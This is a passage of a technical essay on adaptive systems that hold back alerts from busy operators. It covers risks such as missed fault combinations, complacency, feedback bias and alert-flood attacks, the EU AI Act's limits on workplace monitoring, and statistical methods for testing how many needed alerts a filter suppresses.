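Emergencies make operators busy, so a system that holds back more alerts as their workload rises will hold back the most when a missed alert is likely to do the most harm. Suppose 100 non-critical alerts arrive in an ordinary hour, the system holds back 20, and the operator needed 1 percent of those 20. On average, she misses one alert she needed every five hours. In an emergency hour with the same number of alerts, the system holds back 80 because she is busy, and she needed 5 percent of those because more of them reflect real problems. She misses four in that hour, 20 times the ordinary rate.

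The usual answer to the risk of harm is to exempt critical alerts from being held back, as airliners largely do. This exemption is essential, but because each alert is judged by itself, the system can still hold back several minor alerts that together would reveal a serious fault.

A system that judges alerts separately could hold back several minor ones that together indicate a serious problem. Suppose drone 1 reports that its position is drifting, drone 2 that its compass readings disagree, and drone 4 that its radio link is weak. Each of these minor notices turns up in 5 percent of ordinary hours. Radio interference that could bring down all four drones occurs in one hour in a thousand, and produces each notice 80 percent of the time. If the notices are otherwise independent, one alone means a 1.6 percent chance of interference, two together mean a 20 percent chance, and all three mean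 an 80 percent chance.

The remedy is to assess held alerts as a group and send one combined alert when they point to a common cause. The best support comes from Uetz and colleagues' test of a ranking method for security centres, but much of the method's advantage depended on waiting for later alerts, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to wait. The 80 percent figure also depends on the designer accounting for harmless causes. A thunderstorm could set off all three notices, and a designer who forgot about storms would overstate the danger. Software that looks only for known combinations will also miss a fault that nobody has seen before.

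Showing every alert doesn't solve the problem, because a busy operator may not connect them. Conklin and colleagues give the example of a slow series of medium-severity alerts from different parts of a ship's network, which an operator whose working memory is already full never puts together. They also note that acute stress narrows attention, so an operator can fail to perceive genuine alerts at the edge of her view without any outward sign. Some of the alerts a system holds back in an emergency would therefore have gone unnoticed anyway. This is a reason to make a combined alert conspicuous, since the operator might not notice three more icons at the edge of the map.

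### Reading silence as safety

An operator who knows that the system filters alerts may start to assume that silence means all is well. Some of the fighter pilots in Schwerd and Schulte's second study stopped monitoring a display because they expected spoken messages to alert them to anything important. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a pilot with 36 years in high-performance jets who said that most of the pilots he flew with did not check the automation against raw data. He blamed complacency and unwarranted trust. This is one person's impression, but it fits the research that Conklin and colleagues summarise, which found that complacency grows when people have several tasks at once and when automation is consistently reliable.

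Their own proposal creates this risk because it handles more alerts automatically when the technician is busy, so they require two safeguards. The system keeps every alert it handles automatically so that a reviewer can later inspect the decision to hide it. It also requires people to review a sample of these alerts periodically, which is meant to keep them in practice and stop them from assuming the filter is always right. Neither safeguard has been tested with technicians.

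A log helps only after the event, and it must record more than the alert to be useful. A reviewer investigating drone 3's battery would need the awareness and load estimates at the time, the evidence for them, how long the system held the notice, and what happened next.

Random sampling can easily miss wrongly held alerts when they are rare. In the earlier example, the operator needed 5 of the 900 held alerts. A reviewer who checked 300 held alerts at random would have about a 13 percent chance of finding none of those 5, even though the system had held back a tenth of the alerts the operator needed. Reviewing more borderline decisions and fewer obvious ones should find errors faster. The review also has to happen in a quiet period or after the mission, or it becomes another interruption.

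With a visible count, such as "3 held" beside the map, the operator can tell whether any alerts are waiting and open the list when she has time. Aviation professionals' objections to opaque systems support some display of this kind. *Human Performance Risks and Benefits of Adaptive Systems on the Flight Deck* (Dorneich, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) evaluated components of adaptive cockpit systems. According to Schwerd and Schulte's summary of the results, aviation professionals rated low transparency and low predictability as the major risk to safety and acceptance. Schwerd and Schulte add that very few adaptive systems are used on real flight decks because professionals consider them opaque and complex.

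But explaining the system continuously has a drawback. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators work on several simulated tasks at once, while software could take over some of them when a model estimated that workload was high. In some sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. Either the aviators chose when to hand over a task or the software forced the handover.

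The continuous display raised workload, lowered the aviators' comprehension of the situation and their ability to predict what would happen next, and didn't reliably increase trust. Letting the aviators choose the handover improved both comprehension and trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand and making voluntary handovers the default.

The study tested automation that takes over tasks, so it is indirect evidence about held alerts. One number is much less to read than a running explanation. The study supports showing a small count, with the details a click away. The operator could also learn the rules in training and agree before the mission to what the system may hold back. Training takes none of her attention during a sighting, though nobody has shown that it prevents complacency.

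### Fewer alerts, less evidence

Holding back alerts also affects the estimates used to decide which alerts to hold back. When the system holds back a notice about the battery, the operator's knowledge of the battery isn't refreshed, and the system gets no response that it could use to estimate what she knows and how quickly she is working.

An estimate of what the operator knows about a single item can correct itself. If the system holds back notices about drone 3, the gap between the drone's actual charge and the value she last saw grows until it justifies an alert. A general score for her attentiveness can instead become less accurate as the system holds back alerts. Suppose the system shows her only three easy alerts in ten minutes and she answers them all promptly. Her score rises, so the system holds back more alerts and gets even fewer responses that could show she has lost track of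 the other drones.

A system that learns from the operator's responses also lacks data on how she would have responded to the alerts it held. It could collect some by showing her a small random share of them. Suppose it holds 900 notices over a month of missions, on an estimate that she needs 5 percent of them, and shows her another 45 that it would otherwise have held. If the estimate is right, she should act on two or three of the 45. If she acts on nine, the estimate is probably too optimistic. This check is imperfect, since she may have been about to act anyway. It is also safest to run in quiet periods, when her needs may differ from those in an emergency. The statistical argument for it is sound, but none of the alerting experiments described earlier tested it.

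Operators may also adapt to the system. An operator who learns that opening a panel stops its notices may open panels just to silence them, and the system would then record knowledge she doesn't have. Schwerd and Schulte point out that most laboratory experiments, including their own, assume that people don't know the logic behind the adaptation. Real operators would learn it in training, and it isn't clear how their behaviour would change. The openness pilots ask for could therefore make the awareness estimate less accurate.

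### Deliberate floods of alerts

Huang and Zhu use the term "informational denial-of-service" for attacks that hide the real alert among decoys, which take fewer resources to produce than real attacks. Holding back alerts when the operator's estimated load is high could make such an attack more effective, since a flood of decoys could raise that estimate.

The main defence is to exclude from the load estimate any signal that an outsider can influence, as in the submarine proposal. An outsider finds it much harder to change a submarine's depth than the number of messages on its screens.

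This defence makes the load estimate less accurate, since a burst of alerts does make operators busier. It is also incomplete, because a flood that overloads the operator will slow her responses and probably widen her pupils, so an estimate based on either will still rise. Designers could therefore cap how far load can raise the threshold for showing an alert, whatever the cause of the load. The system could also treat an unusual surge as a reportable event and send one alert about it that no load estimate can hold back. These measures are based on how the attack works, and they still need testing against people trying to defeat them.

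### Monitoring the operator

Estimating an operator's awareness and load requires monitoring her at work, sometimes by tracking her eyes or heartbeat. Her consent is a weak protection if she could lose her job for refusing. The monitoring can also defeat its purpose. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work.

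Holding back alerts can also harm some operators more than others, because the system may estimate some people's state less accurately. In one test described earlier, the accuracy of stress-detection software ranged from chance level for one person to almost perfect for another. Suppose two operators are each overloaded 20 percent of the time, and the system judges the first correctly 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, whether or not they are overloaded. It will wrongly treat the first as overloaded for 8 percent of the shift and the second for 32 percent. These errors make the second operator miss more notices, which may make her look less competent. Conklin and colleagues include a check for such effects in their proposal. A designer could measure how often the system wrongly holds back alerts from each operator, and use fixed rules for anyone whose state it estimates poorly.

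The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, states in *Prohibited practices* that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

Whether the ban covers load estimation depends on what data the system uses and what it infers. The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG and typing patterns. They also exclude physical states such as fatigue from the ban. Cognitive load is not among the Act's examples of emotions, such as anger and satisfaction, or among the excluded physical states.

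| What the system estimates | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Load from open tasks or the machine's telemetry | Outside the ban, because it uses no biometric data |
| What she has seen, from where her eyes rest | Probably outside, if the system infers no emotion |
| Fatigue, from eyes or posture | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Load from pupils, heartbeat or EEG | Unclear |
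| Stress, anxiety or boredom from the same signals | Banned, unless the state poses a specific danger |

The guidelines give examples of both permitted and prohibited monitoring. A college may track students' eyes during an online exam to see where they look, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. An employer may measure boredom or anxiety only where stress or poor concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machines or chemicals.

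The safety exception covers only life and health. It could plausibly apply to an operator searching for a person in a river, but probably not to an analyst protecting a company's data. Even where it applies, the employer must consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and may not use the data to judge the operator's performance. A list of open tasks is clearly less intrusive than a chest strap, so an employer would need evidence that the strap provides useful information that the list doesn't. According to the guidelines, employers must also consult workers or their representatives where EU employment law requires it, and data protection law requires consent as well.

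A system that avoids the ban can still face obligations if it is classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a camera that detects a drowsy driver outside the high-risk category for emotion recognition. But an AI system that uses no biometric data can still be high-risk if it is a safety component in, for example, road traffic or electricity supply. An alarm filter in a grid control room might qualify. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), reports that systems used only for safety fall outside the separate high-risk category for employment, provided the employer doesn't also use them to monitor or evaluate staff. The rules for these categories start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

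### Testing before use

Engineers can run an inexpensive early test by feeding the original data from past incidents through the system and counting how often it would have held back alerts operators needed. The recordings should also include ordinary shifts, near misses, and incidents that built up from several minor alerts.

Replay is limited because the operators in the recording saw every alert. If the system had held one back, they might have checked the display themselves or missed the next problem too. After replay, a team can run the system during live operations and have it mark the alerts it would hold, while operators still see them all. This shows which of the marked alerts operators act on, but it doesn't test whether they become complacent. To test that, researchers need simulated missions in which the system actually holds alerts back.

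Before these tests, the designer should state the largest share of needed alerts that the system may hold back. This limit determines how much data the test requires. If a replay contains 20 needed alerts and the system holds back none of them, the true share it holds back could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a limit of 5 percent, the test needs 59 needed alerts with none held back, and a limit of 1 percent requires 299. Few organisations have that many serious incidents on record, so most would have to add planted faults or the minor alerts that operators acted on.

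Hospital research shows that it is feasible to limit the share of genuine alarms a filter silences. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) turns a classifier's scores into silencing rules with a statistical limit of this kind. On a set of intensive-care alarms, a 5 percent limit held in most of the development tests, and the filter silenced 1.5 percent of genuine alarms. That rate might be acceptable for battery notices, but it is much harder to accept for alarms about a patient's heart rhythm.

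Testing many candidate rules also makes the limit harder to support. If a designer tests 100 unsafe rules and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, about five will pass. A simple correction for 100 candidates raises the number of error-free alerts required for a 5 percent limit from 59 to 149. In the intensive-care study, a large set of candidate rules could be certified in only 1 of 15 test splits. Choosing the candidates on separate data first raised that to 8 of 15.

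These guarantees assume that live alerts come from the same mix of situations as the test data. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) states this condition for conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses past cases to set limits on a model's errors. A new type of drone, a colder season or a deliberate flood of alerts would violate this assumption. Holding back alerts could also violate it by changing what operators notice.

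An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate when the operator is overloaded. Suppose 10 percent of needed alerts arrive at those times. A system that wrongly holds back 5.5 percent of those alerts and 0.5 percent of the rest meets an overall limit of 1 percent, although its error rate is eleven times higher during overload. The designer should therefore set a separate limit for periods of high load and, once the system is in use, keep checking both limits with a sample of held alerts. If either check fails, the system can go back to showing every alert until engineers find the cause.
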